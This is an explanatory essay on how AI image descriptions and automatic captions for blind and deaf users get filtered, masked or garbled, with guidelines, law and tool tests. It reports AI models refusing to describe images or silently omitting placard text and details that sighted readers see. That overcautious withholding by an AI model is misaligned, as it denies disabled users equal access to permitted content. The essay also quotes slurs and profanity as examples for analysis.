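# Filtering, errors and fairness in AI-generated descriptions for disabled users

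## How AI descriptions are made and who relies on them

A generated description is text or speech that an AI system produces to stand in for something a person cannot see or hear. Blind and low-vision people use generated descriptions of photographs, screens and the scene in front of a phone camera. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people use them to follow speech and other sound. For decades, web editors, professional captioners, relatives and sighted volunteers did this work. AI systems now do much of it within seconds, but some mask swear words, some omit a person's race or gender, and some give no description of certain pictures.

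### Alt text, captions and audio description

Alt text is a text description attached to an image on a web page or in an app. A blind reader reads it with a screen reader, a program that turns the contents of a screen into synthetic speech or sends them to a braille display, a device with small pins that rise and fall under the fingertips. When the reader moves to an image, the screen reader presents its alt text in speech or braille.

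The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, leaves most of the wording of alt text, the written description of an image, to the author of the page. W3C's *Images Tutorial* notes that a bird's exact appearance may matter little on a website about parks but a good deal on one about birds. The advice is stricter for an image that contains readable text, because the alt text should contain the same words. The accessibility organisation WebAIM counted an average of 66.6 images per home page in 2026, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), and more than one in four had alt text that was missing, repetitive or questionable. AI-generated descriptions are mostly used to fill that gap.

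A caption is on-screen text that gives the speech and sounds of a video or conversation. Speech recognition software can produce captions automatically, but according to W3C's *Captions/Subtitles*, they do not count as accessible until someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. In its example, a caption omits the word "not" and so contradicts the speaker.

Audio description is narration that explains a video's visible action to people who cannot see it. W3C's *Description of Visual Information* tells describers to work "without interpretation, censorship, or comment". That advice follows from the equal-access standard, which holds that disabled readers should have access to what others can see or hear.

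### Who uses them in 2026

AI descriptions are now common among screen reader users. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) covers 1,780 responses collected in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 60.1% commonly used AI to generate image descriptions or alt text, and about half used it for closer analysis of complex images. WebAIM did not control the sample, and most respondents rated themselves advanced users, so AI use may well be less common among blind people in general.

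A 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind covered 1,735 US adults with and without disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers about description and captioning. Among blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI visual description, and 51% of those users did so at least once a day. Users relied on it to read text (93%), describe photographs (78%) and describe videos (39%). Among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 61% used AI captions, and just over half of these did so daily, though the group had only 54 people. Sighted and hearing people used the same tools far less often. Among sighted users of AI description, 9% used it every day.

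Much of this use is through screen readers that people already have. On phones the most common is VoiceOver, which comes with Apple devices. In May, Apple (2026) previewed more detailed AI image descriptions for VoiceOver and automatic subtitles for videos that lack captions, both due later in the year. In a footnote, Apple warns users not to rely on VoiceOver in high-risk situations, for navigation or for medical diagnosis and treatment. On desktop computers the most common is JAWS. Its Picture Smart feature uses services such as ChatGPT and Claude and displays the description in a separate window, according to Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI*. Microsoft extended Copilot descriptions in its Narrator screen reader to all Windows 11 devices in a test build, though not in the European Economic Area, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11's First Insider Update of 2026, KB5072046,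 Brings Copilot-Powered Image Descriptions* (2026). The developers of NVDA, a free screen reader, wrote in *In-Process is out* that testers found its image describer, which runs on the user's own computer, poor and inaccurate, and they left it out of the 2026.1 release.

Other people open a separate app or a chatbot. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States, all of whom used a dedicated tool such as Be My AI or Microsoft's Seeing AI. Participants asked AI for help with many small tasks they used to take to relatives and friends, but they still preferred a person for financial, medical or navigation questions. Be My AI belongs to Be My Eyes, which began by connecting blind people to sighted volunteers over live video and still does. Be My Eyes (2026) reported more than a million blind or low-vision users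 and over ten million volunteers in March.

Heavy reliance on these tools is fairly new. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 blind and low-vision people an app built on a Microsoft image-analysis model and asked them to keep a diary for two weeks. On average, participants rated their trust in the descriptions 2.43 out of 4 and their satisfaction 2.76 out of 5. Models have improved a great deal since. In the 2025 survey, 57% of description users called the results mostly accurate and another 8% called them extremely accurate. The two studies asked different questions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

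### A photograph of a protest

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a protest about access to city buses. A woman in a wheelchair, at the front of a crowd outside city hall, holds up a handwritten sign: "A driver called me a cripple and drove off."

A sighted reader takes this in within a second or two. The slur is the driver's word, and the woman is quoting it as evidence against him. The wheelchair and the sentence together show that she is the passenger he left at the kerb, and that he insulted her for her disability rather than, say, her sex or race. The reader also sees her expression, rough age, skin colour and the size of the crowd behind her, though not how she would describe her own race or gender. The reader learns all this without having to ask anyone or explain why they want to know.

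### From image to description

A model produces a description from an input, and the description passes through one or more filters before it reaches the blind reader who depends on it. Captions are made the same way, with sound as the input.

An AI description may be based on an image file, a camera view, a screenshot or a soundtrack. Some images already have alt text written by a person. If a picture editor wrote "Protesters outside city hall", the screen reader speaks those words, which give the user no hint that there is a placard to ask about. Apple designed its older recognition feature for images without alt text (*Use VoiceOver Recognition on your iPhone or iPad*). In *What's new with voiceover on iOS 27?*, Ozer (2026), an early tester of Apple's iOS 27, found that VoiceOver spoke a short description of every image and, on request, gave a detailed one or answered questions.

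A model then generates the description. Older image-recognition systems attach labels to a picture, estimate the probability that each label is right, and drop those below a confidence threshold set by the developer. They produce lines such as "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass", an example that the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) calls almost useless in practice. They might describe the protest as "outdoor, crowd, person". Most current tools instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It can write full sentences, read the placard and answer follow-up questions.

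Developers train both kinds of model on large collections of examples, and content can first go missing at this stage. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, the models generate statistically probable descriptions from patterns in their training data. If few of the training descriptions mention a wheelchair, or if most leave out the words on signs, the model's descriptions are likely to omit these details too, even though nobody chose to hide them.

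A refusal, by contrast, reflects a choice by the developer. A model refuses when it declines to describe some or all of what it was given, usually because its developer trained it to avoid sexual, violent or hateful material. It might decline to describe any of the protest photograph because of one word on the placard. It might also describe the crowd and the building but omit the placard without saying so, which is harder for the reader to notice.

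Companies can also filter the model's output with a blocklist, a list of words or concepts that a system removes or masks wherever they would appear. A list of concepts filters by meaning, so if gender is on it, "woman" becomes "person", and other wordings that reveal gender are changed too. If disability were on it, the description would also leave out the wheelchair, and the placard would make much less sense. A list of words filters by spelling, so it masks or deletes "cripple" whether the word is spoken by the driver, written on the woman's placard or used in a historian's lecture.

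Users cannot easily tell which of these mechanisms has acted. In AppleVis's *iOS/iPadOS 27 Beta 6 Megathread* (2026), a discussion on a website for blind users of Apple products, one tester reported that the beta would not describe "sensitive content". He also complained that it called his niece and nephew "children", so he could not easily tell them apart in photographs. When he asked a follow-up question, the software gave their gender. It had therefore recognised the gender, but a concept list, an instruction to the model or a tendency learned in training kept it out of the first description. This is one person's account of unfinished software, but it shows how a user can locate a filter by asking a follow-up question.

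Users have some control over delivery, the last step. VoiceOver's older recognition feature announces that an image has sensitive content before describing it, and iDrop News' *iOS 14 Adds AI-Based VoiceOver Descriptions for Images* noted that users could choose what happened with such images. Settings can remove signs of doubt as well as content. By default or by choice, VoiceOver can say "possibly" before a guess, play a short sound, or give no signal, in which case a guess sounds the same as a certainty. Content can also be lost at other steps, but users can reverse only the losses caused by settings on their own, and only if they know the settings exist.

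### Over-censoring, under-censoring and plain error

Over-censoring means withholding true content that the reader wanted and that others can see or hear. A description that renders the placard as "A driver called me a [blank] and drove off" over-censors it, and so does one that mentions only "a person with a sign". Under-censoring means letting through demeaning or misleading words that don't faithfully report the original. "A cripple holds up a sign" would be an example, because the slur is now the system's own description of the woman. The reader does need the same word when it is part of the placard's text. A filter that checks only spelling cannot separate the two cases, which differ in who is using the word and about whom.

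A plain error is a failure of recognition, not a decision to withhold something. If the model reads the placard as "Call me a cripple", it has missed five of the nine words and misread "called", which turns an accusation into an invitation. Another kind of plain error is a hallucination, where the description includes something absent from the original, such as a police officer beside the woman when none was there. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), which drew on interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, found hallucinations as well as misread social situations and identities.

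Some errors are hard to classify. A participant in the American Foundation for the Blind survey reported that AI captions had wrongly shown a coworker saying the N-word. Hanuschock and Silverman treat this as a caption error, and the fault did begin in speech recognition. But the captions also displayed a demeaning word that the coworker had not said, so the result fits the definition of under-censoring as well. A word list would have caught the error, but it would also hide the word whenever someone really did say it, including when a deaf employee needed to know that a colleague had. Better speech recognition would have prevented the error without hiding real uses of the word.

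### Whose interests are at stake

Some users have asked for descriptions and captions that tell them what is there, without censorship. One deaf or hard-of-hearing participant in the same survey wrote, "Do not censor captioning, even in media whose audience may include children." A sighted participant with a physical disability wanted the AI to describe virtually any photograph without objecting to adult content. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent.

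The person depicted or speaking also has interests, which do not always match the reader's. The woman at the protest made her placard to be read, so masking the slur weakens her complaint. She may still object if a description guesses at her race or diagnosis. The coworker in the caption case simply had an interest in not being misquoted.

The newspaper, as the uploader or creator, chose this photograph, very likely because of the placard. Readers may mistake an AI-generated description on its page for the newspaper's own words. That is one reason to label such text as AI-made, as the American Foundation for the Blind proposes.

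The company that runs the system is responsible for the descriptions it produces. It has a reason to filter too much rather than too little, because an offensive description can circulate as a screenshot with the company's name on it, while a missing description leaves nothing to share. Some companies also have a use for the material that passes through their services. When it announced a collaboration with Meta, Be My Eyes said it would supply video collected on its platform to train Meta's AI models, but not images or responses from Be My AI. It expected the data to make Meta's products more accessible to blind people and to improve the models on general tasks.

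## What equal access requires of a description

The case against filtering descriptions rests on three premises, and the photograph of the bus protest is a convenient place to test them.

A description stands in for perception. Carnegie Museum of Art's *Image Descriptions* calls alt text a "surrogate" that takes the image's place when the image is unavailable. A blind newspaper reader has no other version of a photograph, so anything the description omits is lost to that reader.

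Second, other people perceive the content unfiltered. The newspaper printed the placard with the slur legible to any sighted reader. This premise is factual, and it would have been false if the picture editor had blurred the word. Sighted readers would then have missed the word too, and a description that mentioned a blurred word would have treated everyone alike.

The third premise is the moral claim that anyone who withholds content only from disabled people needs a reason that applies only to them. The usual reasons for hiding a slur are that it offends people and that children may come across it. Both also apply to sighted readers, and the newspaper printed the word anyway. A company that hides the word in the description for those reasons applies a stricter rule to blind readers than to everyone else.

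The description should therefore include the word unless there is a reason to omit it that applies only to people who rely on descriptions. One such reason is that a blind reader may believe a mistaken description that a sighted reader would reject after glancing at the photograph. This risk can justify leaving out a detail that the system has identified with low confidence, but not masking a word that it has read correctly. A blocklist masks words whether or not the system has read them correctly.

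### A museum's rule

*On Striving for Digital Inclusion*, from Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York, applies the equal-access standard to image descriptions. Its general rule is that describers should share whatever they can see with people who cannot see it. The museum introduces the rule with a warning: "Instincts for political correctness tend to inadvertently result in redacting information". On this view, describers who leave out details to be polite can do as much harm as those who leave them out because they are prudish.

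The museum applies the rule to visible disabilities, and its sample description of a playground mentions two children in wheelchairs. It also tells describers to transcribe any text in an image completely and put it in quotation marks. For the protest photograph, that would keep the placard's full wording, and the quotation marks would show that the slur comes from the placard, not the describer.

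Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who helped write the guidelines, explained the reasoning behind them in remarks quoted by Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compares Facebook's automatic alt text with the practice of two museums. Bahram said that a wheelchair in a photograph is critical in some contexts and irrelevant in others. He worried about describers avoiding the subject "because it's difficult", which he said leads to "implicit censorship". Matt King, an accessibility specialist at Facebook, complained more bluntly about his own company's product, saying that if everyone else can see that a picture shows Donald Trump, he should be able to know it too.

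### Swearing, nudity and violence in professional guidelines

Captioners and audio describers have had to apply the same principle to material that many people would rather not write down or say aloud, and their guidelines are consistent. Stagetext, a British captioning charity, states in its *Digital Subtitling Guidelines* (2024) that it never edits or alters the spoken word. Undated BBC subtitling guidelines say that simplifying speech for deaf viewers is condescending and frustrates lipreaders, who can see a speaker's mouth form words that are missing from the caption.

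Netflix tells its US English captioners that dialogue "must never be censored" unless the soundtrack has a bleep or a drop in volume over the word. In that case the captioner writes the letters that a listener can hear and replaces the rest with asterisks. If only the first sound of a four-letter word is audible, the caption shows one letter and three asterisks. The caption therefore hides as much of the word as the soundtrack does. Netflix's *Supplementals & Marketing Assets Timed Text Style Guide* has a similar exception for the "safe" trailers that Netflix orders without expletives for all audiences.

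Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* tells writers not to "censor any information" and to be straightforward about nudity, sexual acts and violence. A11y Canada's *Audio Description Guidelines* also forbid censoring such material, as well as political imagery. Netflix does want the choice of words to reflect the programme's audience and age rating, so a describer can use milder words in a children's film than in an adult thriller, but must still say that a fight happened.

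### What the law requires

In the United States the principle has legal force for television captions. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, adopted quality rules in *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014). The order requires captions to include verbatim any words the public can hear in the programme, even those that a broadcaster or captioning agency might find objectionable "when put in writing". The one exception concerns federal restrictions on obscene and indecent broadcasts, where the broadcaster must treat sound and captions equivalently.

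The current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires captions to convey a programme's sound to deaf and hard-of-hearing people "to the same extent" as the audio track does to hearing people. Captions must match the spoken words in order and reproduce any deliberate slang or bad grammar. The FCC overlooks trivial errors and makes allowances for live programmes, but it can act against an intentional violation without first giving the company a chance to respond. Viewers cannot sue under the rule and must instead complain to the FCC or the distributor within 60 days.

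This quality standard applies to television captions whether a person types them or software produces them. Compliance is harder to measure. The FCC's best practices for live captioning define accuracy as the share of words that are correct, and give the example of a 7,000-word programme with 70 errors, which scores 99%. If a filter masked every swear word in that programme, 20 in all, and the captions had no other errors, they would still score 99.7%. Canada makes a minimum score compulsory. Since March 2020, its broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, has required live English-language captions to reach 98 on the NER model, an international scoring method that it applies through Canadian guidelines.

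Image descriptions have weaker protection. In 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet version 2.1, level AA, of W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The guidelines call for a text alternative that serves an equivalent purpose to the image, but they set no accuracy score and no separate test for text written by AI. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for larger governments from April 2026 to April 2027, and for smaller ones to April 2028. It cited correspondence in which a congressman said that generative AI cannot reliably make science and mathematics materials accessible at scale without human oversight.

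A similar rule from the US health department had deadlines of May 2026 or May 2027, depending on an organisation's number of employees, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*. Both rules concern what an organisation publishes, so neither governs the description a blind person gets by pointing a phone at a photograph.

### The dispute over *Queer Eye*

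The law also had a gap around streaming services, as deaf viewers discovered in 2018, just after Netflix released the second season of the unscripted show *Queer Eye*. One fan complained, in a post quoted by PinkNews' *Karamo Brown wants to talk about this issue*, that the captions were bleeping profanity and "changing the profanity used". Rogan Shannon, a deaf viewer, asked Netflix why it did not caption word for word, and people shared his posts thousands of times.

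The BBC's *Queer Eye host backs viewers on Netflix subtitle change* reports that viewers complained about more than swearing. They said captions on various Netflix shows shortened dialogue, skipped passages in foreign languages and corrected dialects into Standard English. Chrissy Marshall, a film student who makes videos about deaf culture, told the BBC she was offended when she could lip-read a difference between the speech and the captions. She said a captioner's job was not to "clean up" language, and that if hearing people could know what someone said, however vulgar, "we deserve to know as well".

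Some of the best evidence of caption errors came from Gemma Rayner-Jones, who could hear and used captions to help her concentrate because of a cognitive impairment. This meant she could compare the captions with the soundtrack. She estimated that she had sent Netflix about 150 complaints in two years and said she had received no response. A viewer who hears nothing can catch a changed word only by lip-reading or asking someone else, so many changes must have gone unnoticed.

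Karamo Brown, one of the show's hosts, promised to raise the issue inside the company. Netflix then replied that a lot of the hosts' dialogue was missing from the captions when it shouldn't have been, and that it was fixing this. It added, "In some cases, we do bleep incidental profanity from our unscripted series."

That answer did not distinguish between two cases that the equal-access argument treats differently. A masked caption was faithful where Netflix had bleeped the soundtrack, because hearing viewers lost the word too, but where the word was audible, only caption users lost it. Netflix's public reply did not help viewers tell which had happened in a particular line, and it did not explain the swapped swear words. The company's current caption guide makes the distinction clear by using asterisks only for inaudible letters.

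Netflix also gave no reason for treating deaf viewers differently. Roger Wicks of the British charity Action on Hearing Loss thought the editing was well-intentioned, but said it could leave people feeling "alienated or patronised" and called summarised captions a "second-class service". The FCC's rules covered programmes shown on television, so they probably didn't apply to series made only for Netflix. The National Association of the Deaf had sued the company and in 2012 won a four-year agreement that it would caption all its programmes, but the agreement had expired. Viewers therefore had to rely mainly on publicity, which worked in this case.

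### What blind people want in a description

Captions can be required to be verbatim because speech already consists of words. A photograph has no transcript, so the equal-access standard needs some account of which details matter. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States, who opened several websites or apps on their own phones and talked about the images they met there. The interviews covered news, social networks, shopping, employers' websites, dating, office software and electronic publications. The paper's title comes from a participant who had heard Facebook describe a picture as "person, shoes, and trees" and wondered whether the person was wearing anything else.

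In all seven settings, at least one participant wanted to know whether people were in the image and what text it contained. Gender and race each came up in five settings. Other details, such as tattoos on a dating site or scratches on second-hand goods, mattered in only one. In an article for Microsoft Research, Stangl explained that people want different content for the same image depending on where they find it. A portrait's description might need details of the place in a news story but details of the face on a dating site.

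The answers about news photographs are relevant to the protest example. One participant said that a photographer might take 1,500 pictures of a protest and the website might use two, and she wanted to know why those two were chosen. Another sometimes wanted the words on a protest sign in the background. A third wanted descriptions to mention race so that she could hold news organisations accountable for racial profiling. One man wanted to know from employers' websites whether the board was "a bunch of white guys". A description that left out such details to be polite would not have met these people's needs.

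Participants disagreed about mentioning race. Some thought a description should include it when the accompanying story concerned social justice or culture. Others wanted it because sighted people had the same information, and others doubted that anyone could establish a person's race from a picture. Preferences about length differed too. One woman wanted as many details as possible and would "rather be on sensory overload", while another no longer had time to hear that a bird was flying over the people. Ofcom's *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services*, from the UK media regulator, encourage broadcasters to offer choice and customisation for a similar reason, though their examples concern how subtitles and signers are presented, not their content.

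The study records the range of opinion but not how many people held each view. Participants' answers about dating sites were also hypothetical, since none of them had used one. Even so, the study is evidence against any single fixed list of details to include or omit, and so against a literal reading of Cooper Hewitt's rule.

### Selection, wording and the people in the picture

The most obvious objection to the equal-access argument is that every description leaves things out. Cooper Hewitt itself recommends about fifteen words for alt text, which is too few to cover everything visible in a photograph. Netflix warns audio describers against over-describing, and the FCC lets captioners paraphrase when there isn't time for every word. If all describers omit things, it may seem arbitrary to single out a missing slur as censorship.

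Bahram's remark about the wheelchair suggests that the answer depends on the reason for the omission. Leaving out a wheelchair because the picture is about something else is editing, but leaving it out because disability is an awkward subject is censorship. A simple test is to imagine a bland detail of the same prominence in place of the awkward one. If the woman's placard had read "Buses for everyone", almost any describer would have quoted it, so lack of space cannot explain leaving out its actual words.

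The test works less well with software. A person can explain why they left something out, but a reader who gets "a person with a sign" from an AI system cannot tell whether the missing details were misjudged as irrelevant or left out because they were uncomfortable. Poor judgments of relevance can do plenty of damage even when nothing is censored. Hanley and colleagues recall an art exhibit in which Facebook's system described a photograph of President Kennedy, taken moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car", which missed the whole point of the picture.

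Follow-up questions let a tool keep its first description short and still give users the detail they want. Cooper Hewitt provides a short and a long description of the same object, and several people Stangl and colleagues interviewed wanted descriptions on demand. An AI tool may reasonably leave the placard out of its first sentence to save time, but brevity doesn't justify refusing to read it when the user asks what it says.

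A different objection is that a description can go beyond what an image shows. A photograph shows a face, hair and clothes, but calling someone a "woman" is a claim about who they are. Bahram accepted this point for race. He said that museums describe skin colour because people can see it, but that people infer ethnicity. Netflix tells audio describers to describe a character's physical attributes rather than guess their racial, ethnic or gender identity. This restraint is compatible with the equal-access standard, because sighted people don't see a stranger's identity either. They see cues and draw their own conclusions, and a description can include those cues.

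Hanley and colleagues note that sighted people judge from many subtle signs, some of which they could not name. A description can pass on only a few of these. A blind reader who hears "person" and "red nail polish" may read far too much into the polish. Describing appearance therefore gives the reader some room for judgement, but the describer still chooses the evidence. The full museum rules on race and gender are meant to manage this problem, with mixed success.

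Even verbatim captions sometimes involve interpretation. Netflix has its captioners spell the N-word with "-er" when a speaker uses it as a racist slur or in a historical context, and with "-a" in slang, song lyrics and other non-racist conversation, so the captioner has to decide what the speaker meant before writing the word. The objection about wording is a good reason to take this kind of care, but not to omit the word, which would leave the reader knowing even less about what the speaker meant.

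The last objection is that the people depicted have interests too. Facebook worried about their privacy and about attaching offensive or mistaken labels to them. Much of this concern applies to the photograph itself. If publishing it exposes someone, it exposes them to every sighted viewer, and the remedy is to blur or remove the picture for everyone. But Hanley and colleagues identify a harm specific to descriptions. Unlike a viewer's private guess about someone's gender, a company's written label can be read by others, possibly including the person it describes. This harm is a reason to describe appearance rather than declare identity, and it meets the third premise's requirement because it arises only from descriptions.

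The standard that entitles a blind reader to the slur on the placard also limits what the description may reveal about the person holding it. Most sighted people recognise Donald Trump, so King was asking only for what they already had. A sighted stranger can't learn the name of the woman at the bus protest by looking at her, so equal access doesn't entitle a blind reader to have face recognition software supply it. Cooper Hewitt similarly names recognisable people but cautions that it may be inappropriate to identify someone who is not a public figure when the context doesn't make their identity important.

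The hardest cases involve emphasis. Sighted people looking at a holiday photograph may notice a friend's wheelchair without giving it much thought, but mentioning it in a fifteen-word description can make it seem to be the subject of the picture. The friend could reasonably object to that. A describer can respect the objection and still give blind friends the information sighted friends get, by mentioning the wheelchair in a longer description or when someone asks.

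## Word blocklists and what they remove

A word blocklist checks the spellings of words against a list. This makes it fast and inexpensive to run, and most of its mistakes come from how it compares spellings. It uses no information about the picture or the person asking about it, though deciding how prominently to mention a friend's wheelchair takes some knowledge of both.

### How a word filter works

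Suppose the woman at the bus protest reads her placard aloud to a television reporter, and speech recognition software captions the interview. The software correctly transcribes "A driver called me a cripple and drove off." Before the caption appears, a filter normalises the text, removing differences that shouldn't affect the comparison, such as capital letters. It then checks each word against its blocklist and alters the caption if "cripple" is on it.

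Amazon Web Services' *Creating a vocabulary filter*, part of the documentation for its speech recogniser Amazon Transcribe, explains that the filter ignores capitalisation and changes only whole words that exactly match an entry. Listing "swear" has no effect on "swears" or "swearing", and listing "marine" has no effect on "submarine". Customers must therefore list every form of a word they want to catch. They can't list phrases, because each entry holds a single word.

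The customer also chooses what happens after a match, and Amazon Web Services' *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words* describes three methods. Masking would produce "A driver called me a *** and drove off". Removal would produce "A driver called me a and drove off", which looks like a slip in the captioning. Tagging leaves the word in place and attaches a hidden marker that other software can use, so a video player could let each viewer choose whether to see the word.

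Speech recognition companies have different default settings for profanity. Microsoft's speech service masks it, though a developer can choose to show or remove the words instead. Google Cloud's *Enable profanity filtering* describes a filter that stays off until a developer turns it on. Microsoft also reserves the right to withhold any word it considers inappropriate, whatever the setting, and Amazon masks "racially sensitive terms" unless the customer contacts technical support to opt out. A deaf viewer of the resulting captions is unlikely to know about either rule.

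Live captions are harder to filter because the recogniser displays a guess and revises it as the speaker continues. A swear word can appear briefly before the filter has a finished word to check. AssemblyAI, another speech recognition company, lets developers prevent this by holding back unfinished text, but this delays the captions.

### Names, double meanings and other languages

Exact matching misses variants of listed words. Searching for listed words inside longer ones would catch "swearing", but also Shitterton, a village in Dorset. Eric Bailey, who writes about web accessibility, mentions the village along with Titz in Germany and Fugging in Austria, and wonders how well residents of such places can communicate about their home through automatic captions.

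Deliberate misspellings create a similar trade-off. If a vision-language model faithfully transcribes "sh1t" from a social media post, an exact filter lets it through. The developer can convert digits to letters during normalisation, or treat "z" as "s", but then the "z" rule would flag Titz as a swear word. In captions, the misspellings come from the speech recogniser. When Bailey said "cunt" to Microsoft Teams, the caption read "count", which no blocklist would contain.

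Other words are offensive in only one of their senses. Bailey gives the example of someone who controls a computer by voice and wants to email a person named Dick. If the software censors the name, the command "Click Dick" won't work. The word is also a common German adjective meaning "thick" or "fat". Julian, in *Azure AI Speech content filter*, complained that Microsoft's service had filtered it several times even though he had set the language to German. He was considering whether he could use the service at all, since the missing words might matter to the conversation.

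Differences between varieties of English are enough to cause filtering errors. One commenter on Microsoft's 2023 announcement of a profanity control for Teams said users outside the United States needed to be able to turn filtering off, because it replaced so many ordinary words in other varieties of English with asterisks. Japanese, Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a filter may not find where an offending word ends. The translation company DeepL says its live transcription product is more likely to mask neighbouring words as well in those languages.

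Quotation is even harder to handle, because the driver's insult and the woman's complaint about it contain the same word. A developer could exempt anything inside quotation marks, which would preserve a placard's wording in an image description but wouldn't help with captions, because speech has no quotation marks. In *Chat profanity filter*, which describes a list meant mainly for schools, Blackboard acknowledges that any such list is "likely to be over- or under-inclusive". The company leaves the filter off by default.

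### What a mask leaves behind

Bailey compares two sentences a colleague might say in a meeting. "This is fucked up" describes a disturbing situation, while "This is cocked up" means somebody has made a mess of something. Masking the swear word turns both into "This is ****** up", so a deaf colleague can't tell whether to be worried or just annoyed.

The two words have the same number of letters, so a mask that preserves only length doesn't distinguish them. Google Cloud's filter would, because it keeps the first letter and replaces the rest with asterisks. Amazon's three asterisks hide both the first letter and the length. Removal is the worst choice here because "This is up" reads as a complete sentence, so readers can't tell that a word is missing.

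A man with an auditory processing disorder, commenting on an article about YouTube captions, described a video in which background noise drowned out a swear word that the captions had masked. The meaning changed drastically depending on which swear word it was. He had to ask a relative what the speaker had said, which captions are supposed to make unnecessary.

### YouTube's empty brackets

He was commenting on an article about a change YouTube made in 2020. Since then, its automatic captions have by default replaced "potentially inappropriate words" with [ __ ]. The mask is always the same length and keeps no letters, so it would turn both of Bailey's sentences into "This is [ __ ] up".

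YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* gives accuracy as the reason for masking words and doesn't mention decency. The setting is meant to help stop those words from "mistakenly appearing" in captions when the software mishears speech. It covers uploaded videos, live streams and automatically translated subtitles, but not the soundtrack or captions that a person has edited, and it doesn't affect whether a video earns money. allison (2020) wrote in *Video Accessibility*, on the blog of the captioning organisation Amara, that YouTube introduced the mask after users complained about swear words that nobody had said. She thought it could be great for people who make children's videos and very frustrating for those who swear on purpose.

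Only the channel's owner, not the viewer, can turn off the [ __ ] mask, by deselecting "Don't show potentially inappropriate words" in the channel's advanced settings in YouTube Studio. As one reader of the 2020 article pointed out, this is odd because the captions exist for the viewer and the uploader may never look at them.

Ahmed Khalifa, who relies on captions, called the default masking of profanity condescending in *Why you should never censor audible profanity in captions/subtitles?* (2020) and doubted that many owners would change it. He also reproduced a screenshot in which the mask hid two words in a sentence but left "jackass" between them. The viewer can still tell that the speaker is being rude about someone, and loses only the exact words.

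Khalifa wanted to hear from anyone who thought masking was a good idea. One commenter, who has ADHD and uses captions to concentrate, came close to supporting it. She accepted his argument but disliked constant cursing, and asked for a choice between captions with and without it. A viewer setting would satisfy both of them.

YouTube has a better reason than the usual one for censoring captions. Its software works without anyone checking, and a swear word transcribed by mistake misrepresents the speaker. In the dispute over *Queer Eye*, Netflix had human captioners and a finished soundtrack, so it could have checked every word. YouTube's mask, however, also hides words that the software transcribed correctly.

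### Seven words in a dozen tools

Bailey tested how common such filters were by saying seven words to various captioning and dictation tools. The words came from comedian George Carlin's monologue about what American television would not allow: shit, piss, fuck, cunt, cocksucker, motherfucker and tits. He said "pause" between them so the software would evaluate each separately. His article is undated, but it includes an update about Teams from April 2023, so the results are probably more than three years old.

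| Tool | Words hidden or changed, out of seven | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Figma, Slack, TikTok and Zoom | 0 | All seven words |
| Twitter Spaces | 2 | Nothing in place of "fuck" and "cunt" |
| Instagram Stories | 4 | Typographic symbols, with a beep |
| Google Meet | 5 | "Piss" and "tits" came through |
| Microsoft Teams | 5, plus 2 misheard | "Count" and "Titz" for the misheard words |
| Skype | 7 | Asterisks, sometimes after the word had already appeared |
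| Apple Voice Control | 0 | All seven words |
| Windows Voice Access | 7 | No uncensored words |
| Dragon Home | 7 | Other words, such as "flock" and "cup soccer" |

The last three rows cover voice control programs, which people with paralysis, arthritis or limb loss may use to write. Dragon's substitutions are harder to spot than asterisks, so someone who dictates "shit" and gets "shipped" may send the message without noticing.

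This was one short test, mostly with one speaker, and words spoken in isolation are harder to recognise than words in a sentence. Bailey also didn't know whether Twitter's gaps came from deliberate censorship or from failing servers. Still, the tools disagreed so widely that their makers can't all have been following the same rule. Meet masked "shit" and allowed "piss", while Teams masked both. Four other tools that people used for much the same conversations masked nothing.

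### Settings since the test

Teams has changed the most. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting to turn the filter off, which Bailey considered inadequate because users had to know it existed. Microsoft (2026) then announced that the filter would be off by default in live captions so that they reflect speech more accurately, citing accessibility and regional rules, including those of the European Union. The change reached most customers in June and is due to reach US government customers by the end of August. It applies only to people who have never changed the setting, and anyone can turn the filter back on.

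Microsoft's documentation is partly out of date. In November 2026, its help page for Teams captions still told users that asterisks obscure obscenities. The free version of Teams lists the control under the accessibility settings as "Filter profane words in Live Captions". Brink's *Turn On or Off Profanity Filter for Voice Typing in Windows 11* reports that voice typing, a separate dictation feature in Windows 11, now also has a switch for its filter.

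In Meet, users can choose the font, size and colours of their captions, but Google's instructions list no profanity setting. Bailey's result may be out of date, but anyone who does see a masked word in Meet has no documented way to reveal it. By contrast, Google's guide *Live Caption* describes a feature that captions videos and calls on Android phones and lets the person reading the captions hide or show profanity.

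Zoom has moved in the opposite direction from Teams, towards more filtering. It masked nothing in Bailey's test, but it now has a filter that an organisation can turn on for all its members. The University of Miami (2024) turned it on in April 2024 for captions in meetings and webinars, recording transcripts and AI-written meeting summaries. A deaf student there who reads the transcript of a seminar on racist language could find the words under discussion missing. The university's announcement referred questions to the IT service desk and did not mention an individual opt-out.

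A Zoom employee promoted the filter in *SAY WHAT?! Zoom AIC now has a Profanity Filter* (2025) as a safety net for moments when people get heated or say something they don't mean. This purpose differs from YouTube's and is weaker, because masking the caption doesn't take back a word that everyone who can hear the meeting has already heard.

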